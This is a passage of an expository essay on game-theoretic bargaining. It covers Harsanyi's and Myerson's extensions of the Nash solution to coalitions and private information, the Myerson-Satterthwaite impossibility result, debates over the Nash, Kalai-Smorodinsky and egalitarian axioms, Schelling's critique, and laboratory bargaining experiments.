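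*A Generalization of the Harsanyi NTU Value to Games with Incomplete Information* (Salamanca, 2018) describes an equivalent definition by the economist Roger Myerson that needs no dividends. It requires that any two parties would each lose the same amount if the other left. Party 1 would lose 6.7 if party 3 left, falling from 46.7 to 40, and party 3 would also lose 6.7, its whole share, if party 1 left.

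What a coalition can earn may depend on what the parties outside it do. In Harsanyi's general theory, each coalition announces a threat against the remaining parties in case the two sides fail to agree, so Nash's 1953 theory of threats is the two-party case.

### When utility is not transferable

Equal dividends require a common unit of utility, which Harsanyi derived from the bargaining problem itself, as Nash had. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, defines the value using weights that multiply each party's utility. The weights must ensure that, in the weighted units, every coalition gives its members equal dividends and the final agreement has the largest total that the whole group can reach. With two parties, these are the units from Nash's proof, in which the agreement with equal gains also has the largest total.

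In the earlier example, A, B and C divide one unit of money, and only B has square-root utility. If A and B can now divide 0.8 without C, maximizing the three-party product still gives A, B and C 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Harsanyi's conditions give them about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.07. A still gets twice as much as B, but C loses most of its share.

*An Axiomatization of Harsanyi's Nontransferable Utility Solution* (Hart, 1985) gives a set of axioms that only this solution satisfies. Pareto optimality, scale invariance and independence carry over from Nash, but they apply to the payoffs in every coalition. The axiom that replaces symmetry requires the members of a group to share equally when a task needs all of them and nobody else. The main addition is an axiom for parties who face two problems at once, which says that if the sum of the two solutions is Pareto optimal in the combined problem, it must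 solve that problem.

Shapley proposed a simpler rival in 1969, which follows from the same axioms when they are applied only to the payoffs of the whole group. Roth published an awkward example for it in 1980. Parties 1 and 2 can work together and get 0.5 each. Either of them can instead work with party 3 and get 0.3, while party 3 gets 0.7. All three together can only choose one of these partnerships or draw lots among them. Parties 1 and 2 prefer each other, yet Shapley's rule gives everyone a third, because it counts each partnership as worth 1 in total, as if the partners could transfer utility to each other.

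Harsanyi's solution gives 0.4 to each of parties 1 and 2 and 0.2 to party 3. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, judged that the difficulties "disappear" under Harsanyi's solution in this and a similar example. That seems a little generous, since party 3 still gets 0.2 although neither of the others has any reason to choose it. Each party also receives a dividend of −0.4 from the three-party coalition, to correct for partnerships that cannot all happen, and it is hard to picture anyone negotiating that.

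The number of coalitions is also a practical problem, because three parties can form 7 and ten can form 1,023. Explicit bargaining games also give the Nash solution weaker support than they do for two parties. Rasmusen said in 2020 that no non-cooperative model of bargaining among n people had become standard.

### Types

Harsanyi's coalitions, like Nash's two parties, know one another's utilities. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, pointed out that parties without this knowledge seem to face an infinite regress. A's best move depends on what A believes about B's utilities, on what A thinks B believes about A's, on what A thinks B thinks A believes, and so on.

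Harsanyi addressed this by assuming that each party belongs to one of several types. A type specifies everything the party privately knows, including its utilities and its beliefs about the others. The game begins with a lottery that assigns the types. Everyone knows the odds, but each party sees only its own type. A is then like a card player who knows the deck but not the other player's hand, a situation game theory could already handle. In equilibrium, each type of each party does what is best for it, given the odds and what the other party's types would do.

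The assumption that everyone starts from the same odds is debatable. Harsanyi defended it by arguing that people's beliefs differ because their information differs, so they should agree on the odds before the lottery, when nobody has private information. He also extended the theory to parties whose beliefs don't fit any common odds.

The lottery is imaginary, so A and B cannot sign a contract before it takes place. Each already knows its own type when they meet. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, Harsanyi used a bargaining example to show that a model in which the parties choose all their strategies before the lottery can badly misrepresent the situation.

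Suppose A knows that B wants more money but not how B feels about risk, a kind of ignorance Harsanyi mentioned. B is equally likely to be bold, with linear utility, or cautious, with square-root utility. If an arbitrator asked B for its type and applied Nash's formula to the answer, B would get half of the money by answering "bold" and a third by answering "cautious", so a cautious B would claim to be bold.

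A procedure is incentive compatible if each party does best by reporting its type honestly when the other does. Theorists can consider only such procedures because of the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They argue that, for any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask the parties for their types in confidence, work out what those types would have done in the game, and impose the result. Anyone with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had a reason to play differently in the original game.

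### Two ways to extend Nash's solution to types

Harsanyi and Selten proposed the first extension in 1972, in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. It gives each type its own factor in the Nash product and raises that factor to the power of the type's probability. For A and the two possible Bs, it maximises

u(A) · u(bold B)^(1/2) · u(cautious B)^(1/2),

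where each u is a type's expected gain. Among all incentive-compatible procedures, the best by this measure offers B a choice between about 0.30 of the money for certain and a 55 per cent chance of the whole unit. A bold B takes the gamble. A cautious B finds the two equally good, so it has no reason to imitate a bold one.

To derive the formula, Harsanyi and Selten had to add axioms about the types. One requires that splitting a type into two that differ only in name changes nobody's payoff. The formula satisfies this axiom because its exponents are the types' probabilities, so two copies with probability 1/4 each count as much as one type with probability 1/2.

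Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derived a different generalisation from three axioms.

- Probability invariance extends scale invariance. Halving a state's probability and doubling the utilities in it leaves every choice the same, so the agreement should stay the same. Harsanyi and Selten's formula fails this test because it uses the probabilities as exponents.
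- Random dictatorship replaces symmetry. If it would be efficient to toss a coin and let the winner dictate the terms, the solution should give the parties what they would expect from the toss. When two parties with linear utility divide money, that is half each.
- The extension axiom is a form of independence. It carries the answer from these easy problems to harder ones, as independence carried it from a symmetric square to other feasible sets in Nash's proof.

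Myerson's axioms may allow more than one solution to a problem. *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2020) compares the two theories in an example with the same utility functions as A and B. A laptop maker with linear utility and a chip supplier with square-root utility bargain over future profits. Only the supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, and only the maker knows whether the other components will be old or new. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new parts. The facts become known before anyone is paid, so lying is not an issue, and the contract can specify a payment for each case.

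| Components | Chip | Profit ($ million) | Supplier's share if Nash's formula is applied to each case | Harsanyi and Selten | Myerson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 12 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Old | New | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| New | Old | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| New | New | 15 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Applying Nash's formula to each case is inefficient. A supplier with an old chip would get 3 or 4, depending on the maker's components, but would prefer a certain 3.5, which costs the maker the same on average. Both other solutions remove this risk.

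Myerson's solution pays the supplier 3.5 for an old chip and 4.5 for a new one, a third of the average profit each chip makes possible. Harsanyi and Selten's formula pays 4 for either, because it depends only on what the types could receive, not on which type brings in more. The three-party product likewise ignores how much each coalition could bring in.

De Clippel and colleagues also compared the solutions with the outcomes of a bargaining game. Each party proposes a contract, then decides privately whether to accept the other's terms or insist on its own. If both accept, a coin toss decides between the contracts. If only one insists, its terms probably prevail, but there is a small risk of no deal. If both insist, the talks fail. When neither party has private information, the equilibrium in which they always agree approaches the Nash solution as that risk approaches zero. With private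 information, and under fairly mild conditions, the efficient limits of such equilibria are all Myerson solutions, which rules out Harsanyi and Selten's solution in the laptop example. This is good support for Myerson's solution where the private information eventually becomes known, but it does not cover cases where the information stays hidden.

Bargaining is harder still to analyze when private information is combined with more than two parties. Myerson extended his theory to coalitions by building on Shapley's 1969 rule. Salamanca constructed a game in which two parties could make a fair and efficient deal without the third, who has private information, yet Myerson's theory gives the third party a considerable payoff. Salamanca's alternative, which builds on Harsanyi's solution, gives a more intuitive answer in this game, but in some games it has no solution.

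### Worthwhile trades that fail

Nash's first axiom was that the parties waste nothing. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that this usually can't be guaranteed when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an object. They considered procedures that are voluntary, meaning that nobody who knows their own value expects to lose by taking part, and budget-balanced, meaning that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. If the two parties' possible values overlap and are spread continuously over their ranges, no such procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

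The reason is easiest to see when both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose every worthwhile trade took place. A buyer with value 0.6 could pretend to have value 0.5 and would trade about half the time, gaining 0.1 more from each trade than a buyer whose value really was 0.5. To keep the first buyer honest, the procedure must give it an expected gain at least 0.05 higher than the second buyer's. Adding up these differences from value 0 shows that a buyer with value v must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also expect to gain at least 1/6 on average. Together, the two sides must expect at least 1/3, but the trades create an expected gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

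The best procedure without a subsidy allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Its expected gain is 9/64, or 84 per cent of the maximum of 1/6. It prevents the 44 per cent of worthwhile trades that offer the smallest gains.

| Procedure | When a sale occurs | Chance of a sale | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher | 0.50 | 0.167 |
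| Best without a subsidy | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 0.28 | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value is below 1/2 and buyer's is above | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | Buyer's value is higher by at least 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.083, half of it for the broker |

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple game that achieves the 9/64. The buyer and seller simultaneously name prices, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. If their values are 0.3 and 0.6, the seller asks for 0.45, the buyer offers 0.48, and they trade at 0.47. If the seller's value is instead 0.4, the seller asks for 0.52 and they don't trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.5. Rational bargainers can therefore miss good deals. Zeuthen's theory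 could not explain these failures, and Hicks attributed them to faulty negotiation.

A fixed price does slightly worse in this example, but it gives nobody a reason to lie. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the loss from private information is at most half the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

The theorem need not hold when each party has only a few possible values. For example, if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 secures every worthwhile trade. The theorem also doesn't apply if someone can compel the parties to take part, because efficient procedures that balance the budget then exist. Initial ownership matters too. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) shows that partners with private values can always pass an asset to whoever values it most,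 provided no partner owns too large a share. A partner who might end up either buying or selling has less to gain from overstating or understating its value.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that how much a person would pay for the object does not depend on their wealth. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, assumed instead that people will pay more for the object as they become richer. They found that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect the parties' utilities too strongly.

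## Are Nash's axioms the right ones?

Few economists object to Nash's first axiom, which requires an efficient agreement, when the parties know each other's utilities. Private information can prevent such an agreement. Symmetry and scale invariance have serious opponents, although Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, describes both as widely accepted and independence of irrelevant alternatives as the axiom that draws criticism.

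### Do lost options change what a party can claim?

Suppose two parties with linear utility divide one unit of money, so the feasible set is the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 and each gets half. A law then forbids party 2 to take more than half. Under the independence axiom the division stays the same, because an even split is still possible. Luce and Raiffa objected that lost options can change what a party can reasonably claim. Before the law, each party could hope for the whole unit and gave up half of it in an even split. After the law, an even split gives party 2 the most it could ever get, while party 1 still gives up half.

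The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution takes this complaint seriously. Raiffa had considered the rule in the early 1950s, and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived it from axioms. Let b₁ and b₂ be the highest utilities each party could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The solution is the Pareto optimal agreement at which

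(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

so both parties get the same fraction of the largest gain they could hope for. After the law, b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 1/2. Party 1 must therefore gain twice as much as party 2, and the solution moves from (1/2, 1/2) to (2/3, 1/3). In the problem of A and B, both could hope for a utility of 1, so the solution equalises x and √(1 − x). A gets 0.618 of the money, compared with two thirds under the Nash solution.

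We can test the complaint in Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. If party 1 proposes first and the discount factor is 0.9, it gets 0.526 without the law and 0.55 with it, because party 2 can no longer ask for slightly more than half on its turn. With a discount factor of 0.99, party 1 gets 0.503 without the law and 0.505 with it, and both figures approach one half as the delay between offers shrinks. The lost options therefore matter only while making the next proposal is an advantage, and losing them would not bring party 1 close to two thirds.

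An arbitrator may still think that the law weakens party 2's claim. But a rule of this kind rewards parties for creating options that nobody will use. If party 2 got the law repealed, it would gain a sixth of the money, even though the parties would then split the money evenly, which the law already allowed.

Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both independence and a modest condition called midpoint domination. Under this condition, each party does at least as well as it would on average if a coin toss decided who could dictate the terms. Rachmilevitch considers Moulin's result probably the simplest and most elegant derivation of the Nash solution. Anyone who accepts midpoint domination but prefers another solution must therefore reject independence.

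### Can better opportunities hurt a party?

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence axiom with individual monotonicity. Suppose the feasible set changes so that party 1's highest possible utility stays the same, but at every level of utility for party 1, party 2 can now get at least as much as before. Under this axiom, party 2 must not end up with less. The same applies with the parties swapped. They proved that exactly one solution satisfies individual monotonicity together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

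The Nash solution violates it. Suppose a feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3/4, 3/4), and the last corner is then replaced with (1, 0.7). The most that party 2 can get rises from 0.75 to 0.775 if party 1 gets 0.75, and from 0 to 0.7 if party 1 gets 1. Whatever party 1 gets, party 2 can get at least as much as before, but the Nash solution gives party 2 less.

| Last corner of the feasible set | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
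|---|---|---|
| (3/4, 3/4) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| (1, 0.7) | (1, 0.70) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Kıbrıs presents the proof of the theorem for two parties. It starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and each party's highest possible utility is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then a point (k, k). The smaller set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (k, k) has the same shape as the first set in the table. It is symmetric, so its solution must be (k, k). Expanding it to the original set does not change either party's highest possible utility, so neither party may lose from the expansion. Since (k, k) is Pareto optimal in the original set, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the solution remains (k, k).

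Party 2 loses under the Nash solution because the new opportunities let it help party 1 while giving up very little. If party 2 proposes (0.77, 0.77) and party 1 proposes (1, 0.7), party 1 would lose 23 per cent of its gain by accepting the other's offer, and party 2 would lose only 9 per cent. Party 2 has the lower risk limit, so under Zeuthen's rule it concedes. This is believable as a forecast, since a party that can make a big difference by giving up little will come under pressure to do so. It is harder to explain to party 2 why an arbitrator should reduce its utility after its opportunities have improved.

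But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can also hurt a party when more agreements become possible. Repealing the law against party 2 taking more than half adds possible agreements and removes none, yet it reduces party 1's share from two thirds to one half. Individual monotonicity permits this because the repeal raises party 2's highest possible utility, so its defenders cannot appeal to the idea that more options should hurt nobody.

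### Choosing between the two

The two solutions belong to a family that Rachmilevitch credits to the economist Joel Sobel. Rescale each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best, and maximise

(½u₁^a + ½u₂^a)^(1/a).

The lower a is, the more the formula favours whichever party has less. At a = 1 it is the rule Peitler prefers, and A gets 0.75 of the money. As a approaches 0, the formula approaches the Nash solution. At a = −1 A gets 0.647, and as a falls without limit, A's share approaches the 0.618 of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Rachmilevitch proposes a compromise in which each party gets at least the smaller of what the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would give it. For A, this allows any share between 0.618 and 0.667.

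Nalebuff (2019) observes that in practice each side argues for the perspective that favours it. A would cite Nash, and B would cite Kalai and Smorodinsky. Eric van Damme turned such disputes into a game, which Kıbrıs describes. Each party names a solution. If the two solutions disagree, the procedure removes all agreements that give a party more than its own solution gives it, then applies both solutions to what is left. Here A's claim stays at two thirds in every round, because removing other agreements does not affect the Nash solution. B's solution gives A 0.618, then 0.644, then 0.656, approaching A's claim. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of solutions, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. This is an argument for independence, but only for parties who have agreed to settle their dispute by this unusual procedure.

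### Should the solution compare utilities?

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) drops scale invariance instead. Its egalitarian solution gives both parties the same gain in utility and makes that gain as large as possible. In the problem of A and B it gives A 0.618, which equals the Kalai-Smorodinsky share only because each party's highest utility is 1. Halving B's unit of utility raises A's egalitarian share to 0.828, the solution of x = 2√(1 − x), but does not change A's share under the other two solutions. Any rule that equalises utilities therefore needs a unit that means the same for both parties.

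In return, it satisfies strong monotonicity, which the other two do not. This means that adding possible agreements never reduces anyone's utility. Kalai proved that no other solution combines this property with symmetry, independence of where the zero of each party's utility scale lies, and a weak form of Pareto optimality that excludes an agreement only if another would make both parties better off.

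The egalitarian solution is only weakly Pareto optimal, so it can waste utility. If party 1 can have any utility up to 2 and party 2 any utility up to 1, with no trade-off between them, the solution chooses (1, 1) and wastes party 1's other unit. Any solution with strong monotonicity and symmetry must sometimes do this. A fully Pareto optimal solution would choose (2, 1). But the rectangle of agreements below (2, 1) fits inside the triangle u₁ + u₂ ≤ 3, where symmetry and Pareto optimality lead to (1.5, 1.5). Moving to the larger set would then leave party 1 half a unit worse off, which violates strong monotonicity's requirement that new options hurt nobody.

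Economists often praise Nash for avoiding comparisons of different people's utilities. Schelling (1980) pointed out that Nash's theory goes further and makes the arbitrariness of utility units a principle. He saw little merit in relying on the assumption that utilities can't be compared if they could be in principle, even with difficulty. He thought an arbitrator might try to measure utility psychologically or physiologically, or set up a legal convention for comparing it. Scale invariance is easier to defend when the theory is used to forecast an agreement, since changing the units doesn't affect how long a bargainer will hold out.

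### Why does caution cost money?

Under scale invariance, the solution doesn't depend on the unit of B's utility, but it still depends on the utility's curvature, which measures B's attitude to risk. Suppose B's utility is x^r, where x is its share of the money. Then r = 1 gives linear utility and r = 1/2 gives the square root. The smaller r is, the more cautious B is and the less money it gets.

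| B's exponent r | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.618 |
| 1/4 | 0.800 | 0.724 |
| 1/10 | 0.909 | 0.835 |

For a very cautious B, most of the value of a deal lies in getting something rather than nothing. Losing 1 per cent of its money reduces its utility by only about r per cent, so it would rather accept a smaller share than risk the whole deal. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's result that a party benefits from a more risk-averse opponent also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so switching to it from Nash's solution does not protect cautious parties.

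When talks can collapse, B's fear of a collapse weakens B's position, and a forecast should include it. But binding arbitration removes that risk. B may also be cautious because of poverty, since losing a deal hurts a poor person more, and the rule would then give less to the person who needs the money more.

A defender can reply that B's caution does not leave B worse off than a fair lottery would. Suppose A and B were bargaining over an object that they could not split. de Clippel (2009), in *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, points out that attitudes to risk would then have no effect, because the parties could only choose the odds of A getting the object, B getting it or nobody getting it. Each would have an even chance of getting it. When they divide money instead, B would exchange an even chance of the whole unit for a guaranteed quarter, and the Nash solution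 gives B a third. So both parties gain from B's wish to avoid the gamble. This is a good reply to the charge of exploitation, but it does not establish that A should get two thirds, because an even split would also be better for B than the lottery and no worse for A.

An arbitrator would also have trouble applying the rule, because a cautious B has a reason to pretend to be bold. According to Kıbrıs, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that the result is an equal split when both parties can do this and are dividing a single good. The penalty for caution belongs in a theory of bargaining under the threat of breakdown, and I would not apply it to arbitration.

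### Must equals receive equal shares?

Nash and Harsanyi both thought that rational parties in identical positions would get the same payoff. Harsanyi's reason was that a rational bargainer will not expect an equally rational opponent to concede more than it would itself concede in similar conditions.

Schelling tested this with an example in which two players can have $100 as soon as they agree on how to divide it, and their utilities are proportional to money. They quickly agree on $80 for one and $20 for the other. The player who takes $20 explains that it expected the other to demand $80, knew that the other expected to get it, and was right about both. Schelling could find no error in this reasoning. If that player had insisted on $50, both players would have been wrong about each other. An unequal split can therefore be rational unless we define rationality to include symmetry.

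If two people can divide the money to the penny, there are 9,999 divisions that give each of them something. To expect the same one, they need a clue that both will notice. Schelling called an outcome that stands out in this way a focal point. An equal split stands out, but an unequal one might too if it matches a figure on a blackboard or if another pair is known to have chosen it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often people choose the equal split.

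Schelling suggested a reason why the Nash solution appeals to game theorists. He imagined two partners who see only the curve of a feasible set and win identical prizes if they separately name the same point on it. He guessed that people already drawn to Nash's theory would name the Nash solution, since they need some rule that picks out one point. The solution might seem rational in bargaining because it is a good focal point for people who have only mathematics to go on. The later discovery of other solutions strengthens this argument, because several rules now pick out a unique point in the same set.

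*Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives an example in which symmetry is harmful. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it to the other, and if both claim it, each loses 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims it with 99 per cent probability and gains nothing on average. If both accept that the asset belongs to one of them, that person gains 99 and the other still gets nothing. The whole gain comes from a shared idea of ownership that favours one of two people with identical payoffs.

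Schelling's other objection is that a bargainer can win by giving up his own freedom to concede. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The seller could do the same by committing to $19,000 first, and if they both commit at once there is no sale. The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet. Union leaders can do something similar by persuading their members that any wage under $2 would be a defeat, which makes it hard for the leaders to accept less.

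Such tactics are rarely equally available to both sides. If we assume that they are, and that everyone knows it, they cancel out. Schelling compared the result to a race between runners who all know they are equally fast. Every race ends in a tie, so nobody has a reason to run. A follower of Nash could answer that a bet only changes the feasible set, and that the formula applies to whatever remains. That is true, but the outcome then depends on who could change the set.

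Harsanyi answered in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (1961). According to Myerson, he proposed a stronger idea of rationality, under which behaviour in a game should depend only on the payoffs. *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (1962) also required the players' expectations about each other to be consistent. *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations* (1966) set out separate postulates for rational behaviour and rational expectations, and claimed a definite solution for every class of games.

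The restriction to payoffs rules out the $80 and $20 split, which consistency alone would allow because those players' expectations match perfectly. Harsanyi needed this restriction to get a single answer from the mathematics of a game, and he and Selten eventually published a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. In Myerson's account, Schelling responded that any theorist's selection would sustain itself once everyone accepted it. I find Schelling more convincing here, because players who need to coordinate have good reason to use a clue that both can see, and it would be strange for rationality to require them to ignore it.

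Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, concludes that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's side of the debate. However, Dutta (2023) treats commitment as a third approach to strategic bargaining, alongside alternating offers and models of reputation. Schelling's objections do not undermine the arbitrator's version of symmetry, because an arbitrator who gives equal shares to people in identical positions is being impartial, whatever those people would have expected of each other.

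### What utilities leave out

All these arguments concern points in a diagram of utilities, and very different disputes can produce the same diagram. De Clippel constructs several such disputes, four of which appear below. In all four, both parties get nothing without a deal, and the Nash solution gives each party a utility of 2.

| What the parties can share | Their utilities | What the Nash solution gives them |
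|---|---|---|
| Up to $4 in whole dollars | Linear for both | $2 each |
| Profits of up to $16 for party 1 or $4 for party 2 | Linear for both, in units of $4 for party 1 | A coin toss between $16 for party 1 and $4 for party 2 |
| The same profits | Square root for party 1, linear for party 2 | $4 for party 1 and $2 for party 2 |
| Four apples and four bananas | Party 1 cares only about the total, party 2 wants a balance | Two apples and two bananas each |

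Nash's symmetry axiom treats all four problems as symmetric, but only the first looks symmetric to someone who knows what is at stake. The economist John Roemer had made this criticism in the 1980s, and concluded that rebuilding the theory on actual goods would require extreme assumptions. De Clippel derived the Nash solution from milder ones. He restated Nash's axioms in terms of goods and preferences over lotteries, and added the condition that preferences about unavailable outcomes should make no difference. A similar derivation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution works only if the parties may bargain over more than one good.

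De Clippel's result answers the charge that Nash simply assumed that utilities are enough, but it doesn't bring needs or rights into the solution. Suppose two people with linear utility share a medicine, and the full dose is worth 1 euro to one of them and 1,000 euros to the other. If they can't pay each other, the Nash solution gives each half the dose, just as it would if the values were equal. Rights can enter through the disagreement point, as when an owner keeps a house that doesn't sell. Need can't enter this way, because a person in greater need often has a worse fallback and so gets less.

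Claims about contribution are hard to settle even between companies. Nalebuff took part in a small company's negotiation with a partner 2,000 times its size, whose lower ingredient prices could save $5 million. If neither side could make the saving alone and both value money linearly, the Nash solution gives each $2.5 million. Splitting it in proportion to size would give the smaller company less than $2,500. Nalebuff is concerned that the same axioms can support different answers when the parties frame the problem differently, and the axioms do not determine which frame is correct.

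The same objection applies to the rival solutions, since they also use only the feasible set and the disagreement point. They differ in which axioms they satisfy. The table covers the two-party case and includes the rule of maximising the sum of utilities.

| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
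| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Midpoint domination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A's share of the money | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.750 |
| A's share if B's unit is halved | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.828 | 0 |

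## Do people bargain as the theory predicts?

Laboratory experiments can show whether people reach the Nash solution, but only if the experimenter knows their utilities. A 60–40 split of money, for example, may fit the theory or contradict it, depending on how cautious each person is.

Early experimenters assumed that utility is proportional to money when the sums are small. Nydegger and Owen (1974) made this assumption in *Two-Person Bargaining*, for which 30 pairs of male students bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar. Ten others did the same under a rule that one player in each pair could take no more than 60 cents. The last ten divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other.

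All 30 pairs split the money equally. The 60-cent limit made no difference, as the independence axiom requires, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would have given the other player 62.5 cents. But to earn 40 cents each, one player took 20 chips and the other took 40. This violates scale invariance, under which the cash value of a chip should not affect the division and each player should have taken 30. Taking 30 chips each would have earned them 10 cents more in total.

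Game theorists were not persuaded, because in Nash's theory bargainers differ only in their utilities, and this experiment assumed that everyone's utility was the same. The stakes were also so small that the players may have cared more about looking fair to the person across the table than about the money.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, found a way to know players' utilities without measuring them. In their binary-lottery design, two players, each with a personal prize, bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. If the players don't agree, neither can win.

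By the definition of utility, if winning has utility 1 and not winning has utility 0, a 40 per cent chance of winning has utility 0.4, however cautious the player is. The feasible set is therefore the same for every pair, and the Nash solution is always 50 tickets each. Raising one player's prize only changes the unit of that player's utility, so it shouldn't affect the division. Whether the players know each other's prizes shouldn't matter either. These predictions hold only if the players satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions and each cares only about their own chance of winning.

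Roth and Malouf had students exchange messages and proposals anonymously at separate computer terminals. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each knew only their own. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) gives the average number of extra tickets that player 1 received.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Limit on player 2's tickets | Player 1's extra tickets, both prizes known | Player 1's extra tickets, only own prize known |
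|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

With prizes of $1.25 and $3.75, the players would have equal expected earnings if player 1 took 75 tickets and player 2 took 25. When they knew both prizes and there was no limit, they settled on roughly 67 and 33, about two thirds of the way from an equal split of the tickets to equal expected earnings. Agreements varied a good deal between pairs, unlike those of the students who had bargained face to face.

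The last column is consistent with scale invariance when prizes are private, but also with players splitting in half whatever both of them can see. The 1982 experiment separated these explanations. In it, 92 students played 184 games over chips they could exchange for cash. In some games, each chip given to player 2 reduced player 1's possible total by two, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. Both players could see this change of scale even if they didn't know what the other's chips were worth. Scale invariance requires 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2, but most pairs who didn't know the value of each other's chips took 50 each.

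So the axiom fails with private prizes too. People move towards equal money if they can compare it, and otherwise towards equal chips. When chips were worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other, and both knew it, 37 of the 41 efficient agreements lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

### Whose knowledge matters?

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) varied what each player knew. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so their expected earnings would be equal if the first got 20 tickets and the second got 80. In half of the conditions, the experimenters told both players who would learn what, while in the other half neither player could be sure what the other knew.

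| Who knew both prizes | Talks that failed, if both players knew who was informed | Talks that failed, if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

According to *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, the division of the tickets depended mainly on whether the $5 player, who gains from comparing the prizes, knew both of them. Talks failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player was unaware of this. The $20 player probably saw a demand for most of the tickets and could not tell whether there was a reason for it.

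These results contradict Nash's theory, which predicts 50 tickets each and no failures to agree in all eight conditions. Zeuthen's theory does no better, since its bargainers always settle when there is something to gain. According to the slides, the wider series of experiments did confirm some of Nash's predictions about risk aversion, so his theory may correctly predict the direction in which risk aversion shifts an agreement even where it gets the agreement itself wrong.

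### Hens, taxes and poor alternatives

In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) tested more of the axioms at once, with money instead of lottery tickets. They recruited 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens by chat and numerical offers, and the players earned a euro cent or a yen for every egg. The twelve versions of the problem differed in how many eggs each player's hens laid, how the eggs were taxed, and how many hens each player would keep if the talks failed.

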